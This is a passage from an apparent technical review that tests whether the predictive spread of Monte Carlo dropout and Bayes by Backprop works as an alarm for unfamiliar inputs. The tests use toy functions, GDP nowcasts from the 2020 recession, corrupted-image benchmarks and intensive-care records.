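The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a very wide ReLU network avoids the collapse. On their other datasets, however, ReLU networks also fitted worse as they grew wider. The general bounds are too loose to apply at the usual widths. Users often down-weight the KL term, which may counteract the effect, but this also narrows the distributions of all weights that the data constrain, as the earlier calculation with the factor c showed.

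Another response is to restore the missing correlations. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and learns an independent distribution for each entry of the thin matrices. Weights that share an entry then vary together. This also reduces the number of parameters. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others needs two million parameters under Bayes by Backprop, but only 40,000 if the thin matrices have ten columns. The tent-shaped example shows why correlations could help in a gap, but the factorisation itself does not ensure that the weights have the right ones.

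### Letting the spread choose the data

Active learning is a practical test of whether the spread identifies unfamiliar inputs. Researchers train a model on a few labelled examples, then repeatedly label the input about which it is most uncertain and add it to the training data. If the model's spread is large where it lacks data, this should work better than labelling inputs at random.

Foong and colleagues tried it on 11,934 records of a naval propulsion plant, with 14 input variables. Each model started with five records and selected 50 more, one at a time. The table gives each model's prediction error on held-out records after all 55. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1.

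| Method | How it chose records | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | Largest spread | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Exact inference, infinite width | At random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field approximation | Largest spread | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field approximation | At random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Largest spread | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
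| Monte Carlo dropout | At random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With exact inference, choosing points by their predictive spread cut the error by a factor of about three. With one hidden layer, choosing by the spread from either approximation did far worse than choosing at random. This disadvantage shrank in deeper networks, partly because random choice did worse there. The best result for either approximation came from dropout with three hidden layers, where choosing by spread gave about 10% lower error than choosing at random.

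The records form clusters at different distances from the average, and the mistakes are consistent with the theorems. The mean-field network with one hidden layer had the smallest spread in its predictions at clusters near the average that it had never sampled, and the largest at distant clusters that it had already sampled heavily. An alarm based on this spread would have flagged familiar inputs and missed unfamiliar ones. With dropout, the spread hardly fell at clusters that the network had already sampled, so the network kept sampling them.

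Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it. Most of its variation lies along a single direction, which makes gaps unusually important. The dataset shows how misleading the spread can be, but not how common the problem is. But economic series also tend to move together, so a similar case is plausible there.

### Dropout on known functions

In the two-neuron example, the spread was proportional to the prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, looked for the same pattern in trained networks. They began with a linear toy model from a 2016 workshop paper by Ian Osband, which has the same formula for the spread as the toy model described earlier. Their version used 500 units to estimate a quantity with an average of 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a spread of 0.22. The measured spread was 0.24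 when the noise in the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.28 when the standard deviation was 10. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 roughly doubled the spread, so the user's choice of rate affected it much more than the noise in the data did.

They then trained small non-linear networks on 32,000 points. Where the data followed a curve without noise, the spread was larger wherever the curve was higher, though the data were equally good everywhere. When the outcomes scattered around a constant, the spread depended on whether the network had a bias in its last layer, a detail few users would think about. With the bias, the network had no spread at all, because it had set its weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias, which dropout does not affect. Without it, the spread was the same for every input and grew with the dropout rate.

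Verdoja and Kyrki suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely, since later non-linear layers can weaken the link between the spread and the size of the output. Their experiments do not include gaps.

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025, also circulated as *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout*), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik tested models on a gap in the training inputs. They generated data from a known function, a sine wave plus a random parabola, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. To 15, 50 or 150 of these points they fitted a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and a dropout rate of 0.15.

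All three fitted the function better with more data. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network were narrow at the data and wide in the gap and beyond the ends, while the dropout interval had nearly the same width everywhere. The dropout network had two hidden layers, so the convexity theorem did not rule out a peak in the gap, but training did not produce one. When the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout interval widened, contrary to expectations from the linear toy model, but it widened everywhere and still had no peak in the gap.

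A second test used two input variables and a surface with fine ripples inside a circle. The training data contained no points from inside the circle. The dropout network received 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process 500, which gave similar fits outside the circle. Inside it, the variance of the Gaussian process rose, but the variance of the dropout network was the same as outside, even though the network made large errors there.

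Djupskås and colleagues also found that pooling the predictions of several dropout networks trained from different random starts gave intervals that widened in the gap and at the ends. Each network had a flat spread, but their mean predictions differed most where there were no data. Pooling networks trained without dropout came even closer to the two Bayesian references. The useful disagreement evidently came from the random starts, so the pooled networks are effectively a deep ensemble. Pooling also removes dropout's main advantage of needing to train only one network.

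The experiment used only small networks and a single dropout rate, 0.15, and the researchers compared the intervals mainly by eye. The Gaussian process had an RBF kernel, whose variance rises away from the data by design, and the sampled network used tanh neurons while the dropout network used ReLU. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the models and not to dropout. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

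Even if other settings would give a better spread, a user may have no way to recognise them. The engineering tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* maps the dropout uncertainty of one toy problem under different dropout rates, training lengths and architectures, and the maps are highly inconsistent. Training had converged after about 500 passes through the data and showed no overfitting until 10,000. The usual check, the error on held-out data, therefore gives little reason to prefer one stopping point in that range, although the choice affects which inputs look uncertain.

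### Far from the data

The theory is more favorable outside the range of the data. A convex variance that is not constant must rise without limit in at least one direction, as it does in the two-neuron example and as the spread of the ReLU networks did on the carbon dioxide series. But it need not rise in every direction. If relu(x) were the only hidden neuron, both the prediction and the spread would be zero at every negative x.

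For classifiers, *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves a more general result. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually stays in one outer region, where the scores grow in proportion to its distance from the origin. An ordinary classifier's confidence then approaches 1. If the weights have a normal distribution, the spread of the scores also grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, the confidence of the averaged prediction then levels off below 1, even if only the last layer's weights have a distribution.

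The width of q determines how far below 1 the average confidence stays. In the linear classifier with the score w × x, every sampled network becomes certain when x is very large, so the average confidence is the share of sampled networks that choose the more popular class. If w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 2.3% of the sampled weights are negative and the confidence levels off at about 97.7%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a negative weight is at least twenty standard deviations from the mean and practically never occurs. The limit is then still technically below 1, but the sampled networks would show no disagreement for an alarm to measure.

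Bayes by Backprop uses normal distributions, so the theorem covers it. But Kristiadi and colleagues ran their experiments with Laplace approximations, which fit a normal distribution around the weights of an already trained network. The theorem does not apply to dropout, because dropout's q is not normal.

The same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, later proposed a remedy for the remaining overconfidence in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They attribute the problem to the variance of the scores, which grows only with the square of the distance, and add a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube. Far enough out, the spread of the scores then outgrows their average size, and the classifier gives every class the same probability. Adding the process to a trained network does not change the network's average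 scores. In its basic form, however, the method adds almost no variance around the origin, where it assumes the data to be, so it would not make up for uncertainty missing there.

Premise 3 therefore has the most support for inputs far outside the training range and the least for inputs in gaps in the training data. In gaps, dropout with one hidden layer cannot satisfy the premise, and deeper networks have usually failed to. Many economic series moved dozens of standard deviations in 2020, which puts that year far outside the training range. A quarter in which every series has an ordinary value but the combination is new may instead lie in a gap, where neither method gives a good reason to expect the spread to widen.

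## The spread of GDP nowcasts in the 2020 recession

The 2020 recession was a good test of whether the spread would widen, and Németh and Hadházi included it in their study of both methods on US GDP growth. They conclude that both methods adjust their uncertainty to the crisis, and their figures support this from May 2020 onwards. In April, however, the spread was narrow even though the nowcasts were among the least accurate.

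### Data, networks and benchmark

Németh and Hadházi nowcast the percentage change in GDP from one quarter to the next, without converting it to an annual rate. Their inputs come from FRED-MD, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis database of 134 monthly series on output, employment, housing, prices and financial markets. For the test period, they used the editions of the database that forecasters had at the time.

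Both methods use a one-dimensional convolutional network, which detects patterns across a few consecutive months at a time. Its first layer condenses the 134 series into a small number of weighted sums, and a penalty drives many of these weights to zero. This is sensible with so few observations, but it limits the spread's use as an alarm, because a series with a weight of zero cannot affect the spread, however unusual its values are.

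The training window covers 200 quarters, initially from 1960 to 2009. The next eight quarters determine when training stops, and the quarter after those is the test. The window then moves forward one quarter at a time, which gives 44 test quarters from 2012 to 2022. If the eight quarters move with the window, the training data for the mid-2020 nowcasts ended in the first half of 2018, so it contained nothing like the pandemic.

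Each test quarter has three nowcasts, one per month. Each month's edition of the database usually ends with the previous month's data. Németh and Hadházi fill the gap with a first-order autoregression for each series, which predicts the next value from the last one and pulls the prediction towards the series' average.

They draw 100 predictions for every nowcast and add no noise term, so the uncertainty they report is the predictive spread and nothing else.

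The benchmark is a dynamic factor model that extracts a single common factor from four series: manufacturing output, personal income, sales and employment. The variance of its nowcasts is constant by construction, so its intervals could not have widened in 2020. Outperforming it in this respect is therefore a weak test of a method.

### Accuracy

The table gives each model's error divided by a simpler model's error, so values below 1 are improvements. Each cell shows this ratio first for root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large misses extra weight, and then for mean absolute error.

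| Comparison | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model against constant growth | 0.50 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.33 / 0.47 |
| Bayes by Backprop against constant growth | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.20 / 0.37 |
| Monte Carlo dropout against constant growth | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.38 | 0.20 / 0.37 |
| Bayes by Backprop against factor model | 1.32 / 1.16 | 0.92 / 1.07 | 0.61 / 0.78 |
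| Monte Carlo dropout against factor model | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.59 / 0.78 |

Dropout beat the factor model in all three months, while Bayes by Backprop clearly beat it only in the third. Only dropout's improvement in RMSE in the third month was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level.

The second and third quarters of 2020 account for most of the differences. The published ratios and the factor model's RMSE imply that these two quarters contributed about 90% of the squared error of Bayes by Backprop's first-month nowcasts and about 82% of dropout's. Without them, the first-month RMSE would be about 0.60 percentage points for Bayes by Backprop and 0.55 for dropout. In the third month, it would be 0.58 and 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the factor model. Németh and Hadházi attribute the advantage of Bayes by Backprop largely to the pandemic.

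### The nowcasts of 2020

GDP fell by 8.220% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by 7.473% in the third. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the study's figures.

| Month of nowcast | Method | Actual | Mean | Spread | Error ÷ spread | Spread ÷ size of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bayes by Backprop | −8.220 | −0.061 | 0.287 | 28.4 | 4.70 |
| April | Dropout | −8.220 | −0.657 | 0.480 | 15.8 | 0.73 |
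| May | Bayes by Backprop | −8.220 | −5.713 | 1.809 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| May | Dropout | −8.220 | −9.284 | 3.669 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| June | Bayes by Backprop | −8.220 | −8.144 | 2.656 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| June | Dropout | −8.220 | −8.433 | 3.153 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| July | Bayes by Backprop | 7.473 | −1.073 | 1.232 | 6.9 | 1.15 |
| July | Dropout | 7.473 | 8.557 | 2.831 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| August | Bayes by Backprop | 7.473 | 4.101 | 2.389 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
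| August | Dropout | 7.473 | 9.621 | 2.923 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| September | Bayes by Backprop | 7.473 | 6.778 | 1.783 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| September | Dropout | 7.473 | 8.359 | 2.433 | 0.4 | 0.29 |

In April both methods predicted a roughly flat quarter with a narrow spread, and missed by about 8 percentage points. By June both were almost exactly right, but the spread had grown more than ninefold for Bayes by Backprop and more than sixfold for dropout. One would normally expect the spread to shrink over a quarter, since each month of data leaves less to predict.

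Németh and Hadházi say the two methods replicate a stochastic volatility model, in which the noise variance changes over time. In their graphs, the intervals widen during and after the crisis and return to their old width by 2022. If the training windows moved as described, the second quarter of 2020 did not enter the training data until the nowcast of the third quarter of 2022. The intervals therefore probably narrowed because the inputs had become ordinary again, not because the networks had learned from the pandemic.

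### Strange inputs and large errors

The spread of the nowcasts would have worked as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs in 2020, though it may not have suited other purposes. In May, when the figures for April began to arrive, the spread was more than six times its April value with both methods.

The spread was a poor warning of large errors. If an error of more than 2 percentage points counts as large, the AUROC for telling large errors from small ones is 0.25 across each method's six nowcasts, which is worse than guessing. Six nowcasts are very few, and adding the calm quarters, with their narrow spreads and mostly small errors, would probably raise the figure. But the spread would still give no warning about the two April nowcasts. A spread threshold of 1 percentage point would have flagged every other nowcast in the table.

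The June nowcasts illustrate the opposite mistake. Their errors, 0.08 points for Bayes by Backprop and 0.21 for dropout, were well below those of a typical quarter, so an alarm would have sent two of the most accurate nowcasts to a person for checking. This mistake is easier to defend than a miss of 28 spreads, which luck cannot explain. A network that extrapolates far beyond its data may be right by luck, and a wide interval is then appropriate. If the spreads had been the right size in June, errors this small would have had a probability of about 2% for Bayes by Backprop and 5% for dropout. The spreads may have been too wide, or the networks may have been lucky, and one quarter is not enough to tell which.

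### What had arrived by April

In fairness to both methods, little unfamiliar data had reached the networks. Most of the data in the April edition of the database ended in March, and the economy had shut down only in the second half of that month. On this view, the methods failed in April because the break was not visible in the inputs, and the approximation was not at fault.

This reply is mostly right, but some strange data had arrived. New claims for unemployment benefits, one of the 134 series, had reached record levels in the last weeks of March. Either this series had little weight in the first layer or the rest of the network did not amplify it.

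Filling in missing months with an autoregression also made the quarter look more normal than it was. Suppose a series was 6 standard deviations below its average in March and the autoregression's coefficient is 0.3. The filled-in value for April is then only 1.8 standard deviations below average. The network receives this value as if it were an observation, so the spread leaves out the uncertainty about the missing months, which was the largest source of uncertainty in April. Drawing many plausible values for each missing month and running the network on each would generally widen first-month spreads, but an autoregression fitted to earlier decades would have been very unlikely to produce a value as extreme as the true one for April 2020.

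This reply doesn't help users much, because an alarm would have been most valuable in April. By late May, anyone who followed the news already knew that the quarter was unlike any other.

### Size or unfamiliarity

From May onwards, both the inputs and the predicted changes in GDP were extreme, so the spread would have widened even if it depended only on the size of the prediction. Earlier experiments found that dropout's spread can grow with the size of the prediction because its noise multiplies the network's activations.

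The dropout figures fit this explanation well. In five of the six nowcasts, the spread was between 0.29 and 0.40 times the size of the mean, whether GDP was collapsing or recovering. With 100 samples, a standard deviation is accurate to about 7%, so chance alone probably does not explain the whole range of ratios. In April the ratio was 0.73, but it is not very informative because the mean was close to zero.

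Bayes by Backprop provides better evidence of a response to unfamiliar inputs, because its spread widened without a large prediction. Its July nowcast was only −1.073, but its spread was 1.232, more than four times the April value. By then the inputs included the April collapse and the partial recovery of May and June.

Even so, large values earlier in the network may have widened the spread. If two neurons contribute +6 and −6 to a prediction, their contributions cancel in the mean, but their random variations still add to the spread. A spread produced this way would widen for extreme inputs like those of 2020, but it might not widen for an unusual combination of ordinary values.

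The dropout spread for the second quarter of 1978 could help to separate the two explanations. Real GDP grew by almost 4% in that quarter, which was in the training data. A spread of around 1.3, about a third of the prediction, would therefore mean that the spread follows the size of the prediction. A much smaller spread would favour unfamiliarity.

The July nowcasts also show how much uncertainty a single method's spread can miss. From the same database, Bayes by Backprop predicted a fall of 1.1% and dropout a rise of 8.6%, a gap of 9.6 points that is more than three times the larger of the two spreads. Comparing the two networks would have given a much stronger warning than either spread. It would also have failed in April, however, when their nowcasts differed by only 0.6 points.

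### The direction of the error

Németh and Hadházi also suggest that the skew of the predictions, meaning a longer tail on one side, indicates the likely direction of the error. Dropout's predictions had a longer tail towards large falls in the second quarter of 2020 and towards large gains in the third.

The outcomes do not support this use. Six of the twelve distributions had a statistically significant skew, and the outcome lay on the side of the longer tail in only two of them, both for the second quarter. All three dropout nowcasts for the third quarter had a longer upper tail, and growth came in below the mean. This is not very surprising, because a few very high values pull up the mean of such a distribution, so more than half of the probability usually lies below it.

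The sign of dropout's skew matched the sign of its prediction in all six nowcasts, so the skew may be another effect of noise that grows with the prediction. *Modeling and Forecasting Macroeconomic Downside Risk* (Delle Monache, De Polis and Petrella, 2024) gives independent evidence that the risks to growth are lopsided in recessions. It models the changing distribution of American GDP growth directly and finds negative skew before and during recessions, often after financial conditions have worsened. But a negative skew that appears only when the network already predicts a collapse adds little warning.

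### The calm years and the missing noise

Between 2012 and 2019, both methods' nowcasts were about as accurate as the factor model's, but their intervals were much narrower. Németh and Hadházi extended the intervals two spreads on either side of the mean, and growth still fell outside them in several quarters.

The missing noise term is the likely reason. Suppose dropout's ratio of spread to prediction was also about 0.35 in ordinary quarters, when growth is around 0.7%. The spread would then be about 0.25. With a typical error of 0.55, an interval of two spreads on either side of the prediction would contain only about 64% of outcomes, instead of the correct 95%.

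The factor model had the reverse problem. Its intervals contained actual growth in 42 of 44 quarters, or 95%, as intended, missing only the third quarter of 2020 and the first quarter of 2022. Yet the model missed the 2020 rebound by 4.4 points without showing any extra uncertainty.

Adding noise to the spread of the nowcasts would have corrected it in the calm years but not in April 2020. With a noise standard deviation of 0.6, Bayes by Backprop would have had a total standard deviation of about 0.67 that April, and the outcome would still have been 12 standard deviations from the nowcast. For dropout, with noise of 0.55, the outcome would have been about 10 standard deviations away.

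Németh and Hadházi judge the distributions by graphs and descriptive statistics, and explain that it is hard to choose a reference distribution for comparison. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the actual outcome, does not need one. If we treat the predictions as normally distributed, Bayes by Backprop scores about −404 for April and −1.9 for June. A forecaster with the same mean in June and a standard deviation of 0.6 would have scored −0.4. The needlessly wide spread in June therefore lowered the score by about 1.5 points, while the narrow spread in April lowered it by about 400. Averaged over all 44 first-month nowcasts, the April miss alone would lower the score by about 9 points, enough to outweigh any advantage in the other quarters.

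The test period also contains only one recession, because the 2007–09 recession is in the training data. The study therefore cannot show how the spread would respond to a downturn of ordinary size.

### Modelling the noise directly

Economists have another way to make intervals widen in a crisis, which is to let the noise variance itself change over time. Hauzenberger, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Macroeconomic Analysis*, combine this with neural networks. They sample the weights with a procedure that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so their posterior should be much closer to the exact one than that of either dropout or Bayes by Backprop. Each month has its own noise variance, which evolves as

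log variance = long-run level + ρ × (last month's log variance − long-run level) + random shock

The persistence ρ is close to 1, so volatility fades slowly. Suppose the long-run standard deviation is 0.5, a crisis raises it to 4, and ρ is 0.95. Without further shocks, the standard deviation is still 3.6 a month later and about 1.5 after a year.

This model estimates volatility from its own past errors. Unlike the predictive spread, it can therefore respond to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome even when the inputs are not unusual. It responds only after at least one large error, and it can keep the intervals wide for months after the risk of large errors has fallen.

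Hauzenberger and colleagues forecast inflation, industrial production and employment one month ahead from 2000 to 2020. They compared their networks with several other models, including Bayes by Backprop with constant noise. The table shows average log scores relative to a linear model with changing noise variance, when the models used all 120 input series. A positive score means a model did better than the linear model, and the ranges cover six network designs.

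| Target | Sampled networks, changing noise | Sampled networks, constant noise | Bayes by Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.08 to 0.09 | −0.07 to −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Industrial production | 0.16 to 0.17 | −0.73 to 0.03 | −0.41 |
| Employment | 0.36 to 0.41 | −6.05 to 0.28 | −0.87 |

Bayes by Backprop scored below the linear model here and in all six comparisons with fewer inputs because its stated uncertainty was poor. Its point forecasts were good. For industrial production, its RMSE was 7% lower than the linear model's, while the sampled networks improved on the linear model by only 2 or 3%.

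The mean-field approximation is probably not to blame. Without changing noise (middle column), five of the six sampled designs did far worse than Bayes by Backprop on employment, despite their better posterior. A few extreme months could explain such scores. Employment fell by a record amount in April 2020, and a single outcome about 55 standard deviations from the forecast could produce an average of −6 over 252 months. Better inference over the weights evidently did not make most of these networks uncertain enough. The architecture mattered too, since the sixth design, a deep network that selected a separate activation function for each layer, scored 0.28.

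The full model's gains in the pandemic came from wider predictive distributions, not better point forecasts. Hauzenberger and colleagues report large improvements in log scores for industrial production and employment in early 2020, while point forecasts stayed close to those of the linear model. This supports letting the noise variance change over time to get intervals that reflect the actual uncertainty. It is weaker support for using the variance as an alarm, because the log score does not measure whether the variance rose before or after the large errors.

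### Newer density forecasts

Modelling volatility explicitly has had mixed results in more recent work. The appendix to *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (2026) reports how accurately two such models forecast GDP four quarters ahead. In normal times they improved on their benchmark by 28% and 30%. In the financial crisis they were 16% and 4% worse, and in the pandemic both were more than 4% worse. In *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions* (2025), three models with time-varying volatility all failed a test of whether their 68% intervals for GDP two years ahead had the right coverage. Both results concern much longer horizons than a nowcast, but they suggest that letting the variance change does not guarantee accurate forecasts or correct coverage.

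The approach seems to work better where outcomes arrive quickly. *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares volatility models for eight stock indices. During the pandemic, one neural version had the best density score for all eight, although several other neural versions were statistically hard to distinguish from it. A model of share prices can update its variance after every trading day, while a model of GDP gets only four new outcomes a year.

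A network can also predict the noise variance from the inputs, before any forecast error occurs. *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling* describes a network whose shared layers feed two branches, one for the mean and one for the volatility. A final function keeps the volatility positive, and the procedure repeats the training on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) compares density forecasts and reports that a network of this type, the Hemisphere Neural Network, had larger and steadier gains in log scores than its competitors and fewer catastrophic failures.

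This is probably the most promising alternative for intervals around a nowcast, but it has a weakness as an alarm. The volatility branch learns from the training data which inputs came with large errors, so it has to extrapolate for unfamiliar inputs, just as the mean does. From data before 2020, it could have learned that financial stress precedes large errors, but not how a government-ordered shutdown affects forecast accuracy, because those data included no such shutdown.

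Goulet Coulombe's results also bear on whether a person should take over a nowcast after an alarm. For GDP one quarter ahead, several models, including neural networks, had a lower average squared error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But the professionals' worst errors were much smaller, which Goulet Coulombe thinks may reflect their judgement of context. In April 2020, that context included closed shops and empty airports, which were not among the 134 series.

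## Tests on images, text and clinical records

Twelve nowcasts from one recession cannot show how much the spreads on familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Benchmarks on images, text and records contain thousands of shifted cases, so they are a better test of premise 4, that the rise in the spread is large enough to separate the two groups. Many of these benchmarks score the entropy of the averaged prediction, which combines disagreement among the sampled networks with any uncertainty common to all of them. They therefore test a slightly different alarm from one that uses the spread alone.

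### Corrupted photographs and scrambled records

In the founding 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of data, then tested them on shifted inputs and on inputs from other datasets.

- They rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways in growing steps, and used pictures of letters as foreign inputs.
- They applied 80 corruptions (16 types, such as blur, at five strengths) to photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. House numbers served as foreign inputs for CIFAR-10.
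- They trained on newsgroup posts about ten topics, then tested on ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection.
- They took 37 million records of online advertisements, labelled by whether the user clicked, and replaced a growing share of the category entries with random ones.

The comparison included Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes by Backprop, versions of both that randomise only the last layer, deep ensembles of ten networks, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's raw scores by a single number T, chosen on held-out familiar data, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change which class ranks first.

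The table gives the median calibration error and the median Brier score across the shifted versions of each dataset. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, so it penalises wrong predictions as well as poorly calibrated confidence. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Method | CIFAR-10: calibration error / Brier | ImageNet: calibration error / Brier | Advertisements: calibration error / Brier |
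|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.425 | 0.102 / 0.733 | 0.097 / 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.392 | 0.072 / 0.726 | 0.113 / 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.349 | 0.043 / 0.754 | 0.085 / 0.373 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.136 / 0.416 | 0.071 / 0.723 | 0.100 / 0.379 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.064 / 0.363 | not reported | 0.254 / 0.512 |
| Bayes by Backprop, last layer only | 0.135 / 0.431 | 0.106 / 0.766 | 0.127 / 0.396 |
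| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.299 | 0.032 / 0.667 | 0.100 / 0.366 |

Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift grew stronger. Deep ensembles did best overall, with the lowest median Brier score on all three datasets, and their advantage was largest under heavy corruption. On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the calibration error was above 0.110 for the ensemble, 0.174 for dropout and 0.180 for temperature scaling. Ordinary and dropout networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shifts, so size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of ten.

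Dropout clearly beat temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet its calibration error was lower, but its Brier score was worse than even the ordinary network's. This suggests that dropout's confidence matched its accuracy more closely but its predictions were less informative.

Bayes by Backprop had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on clean digits, but by far the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was also confidently wrong much less often than the others. It did not repeat this success on larger problems. To make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues randomised only one layer in each block of the network, removed a standard normalisation step and carefully tuned the starting values. They describe it as difficult to get working on ImageNet and on the type of network they used for text.

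It failed completely on the advertisements, with the same scores at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the shifted datasets. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would get almost exactly these scores and would never trigger an alarm.

### Calibration and ranking

An alarm could still work despite the rising calibration errors, because calibration and ranking are separate qualities. If a classifier's confidence falls less than its accuracy on blurred photographs, the classifier becomes overconfident, but an alarm might still detect the drop in confidence.

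Conversely, temperature scaling with two classes can improve calibration but cannot change the AUROC, because dividing every score by T leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one photograph has scores of 6 and 5 for two classes and −10 for eight others, while another has a score of 5 for one class and 0 for nine others. Without scaling, their highest probabilities are 0.73 and 0.94, so the first photograph looks less certain. With T = 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the second looks less certain. Whether such changes help detection depends on the data.

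Inputs that belong to none of the training classes have no correct label, so Ovadia and colleagues compared the entropy of the predictions rather than their accuracy. After training on digits, most methods gave confident, low-entropy predictions for pictures of letters, but Bayes by Backprop gave predictions with higher entropy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on house numbers. This is weak evidence that it detects unfamiliar inputs well, because a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy on familiar photographs.

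The text results are more informative because they compare familiar posts, new topics and foreign sentences. For most methods the entropy was highest on the foreign sentences and lowest on familiar posts, as an alarm requires. Dropout separated the groups better than the ordinary network did, but only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the new topics, where temperature scaling hardly raised it.

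Last-layer dropout was about as uncertain as full dropout on familiar posts but less uncertain on new topics and foreign sentences, so it would make a worse alarm. This is probably because all its sampled networks share the same features, which may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Ovadia and colleagues also trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, then added sequences from 60 new classes to the test data. Even with the deep ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. Dropout did better than temperature scaling.

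### Patients unlike those in the training data

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) object in *Trust Issues* that tests on artificially corrupted inputs are a poor guide to medical practice. A method can stay fairly accurate on shifted inputs without being able to detect them, and real patients differ from the training population in more complicated ways than a blurred photograph differs from a sharp one.

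One test used the records of intensive-care patients. The networks had to predict from the first 48 hours of data whether a patient would die in hospital. The records came from two databases, MIMIC-III, which covers 21,139 stays at a hospital in Boston, and eICU, which covers 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. The 588 inputs were six statistics for each of 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, over each of seven periods. The uncertainty scores included the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities, so this directly tests the predictive spread.

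Dropout predicted deaths about as well as an ordinary network, with an AUROC of 0.849 on MIMIC-III and 0.844 on eICU. Bayes by Backprop reached only 0.628 and 0.611, although Ulmer and colleagues tried 60 settings on each database. They suspect that the mixture prior of Blundell and colleagues was not flexible enough for so many varied inputs.

For the main test, the researchers removed one group of patients at a time from the training data and checked whether the uncertainty scores could identify that group. The groups differed in sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis, and one consisted of newborns. The scores identified only the newborns, and for the other groups they were close to guessing or worse.

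The newborns were also the group for which an alarm mattered most. The dropout network's AUROC for predicting their deaths was 0.34, so it tended to assign higher risk to the babies who survived than to those who died. The alarm would have worked for them, but it would have failed for emergency admissions, where the AUROC for deaths fell to 0.74 and the uncertainty scores were barely as good as guessing. The emergency case is somewhat extreme, because emergencies make up 87% of the stays in MIMIC-III and the network was trained on the few remaining patients.

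Ulmer and colleagues also tried two simple models that ignore the outcome and measure how unusual a record's inputs are. They too had trouble with many of the groups. The held-out patients were apparently scattered among the others, even though many of their measurements differed on average. If so, part of the failure lies in premise 1 rather than in the two methods, because no score can separate groups whose records largely overlap.

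This explanation does not apply to the test in which they trained on one database and treated the other as unfamiliar. A two-dimensional map of the records showed the two databases as almost completely separate, and the models of the inputs detected the change best. When the network was trained on MIMIC-III, Bayes by Backprop did well and dropout improved slightly, but neither result held when the databases were swapped. The missed alarms would have done little harm, however, because dropout predicted deaths in the unfamiliar database with an AUROC of 0.87, whichever database it was trained on.

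### Why absurd values can look safe

Ulmer and colleagues picked one input at random, multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient, and repeated this for 100 inputs. Larger factors should have made the altered records easier to detect. With most methods, including dropout, the network instead became more certain as the factor grew, and the AUROC fell until it was far below 0.5.

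They attribute this to how a classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each class. These regions can extend indefinitely, so an absurd record may lie deep inside one, where the network is very confident. Averaging several networks with slightly different boundaries widens the uncertain strip between the regions but doesn't stop them from extending indefinitely.

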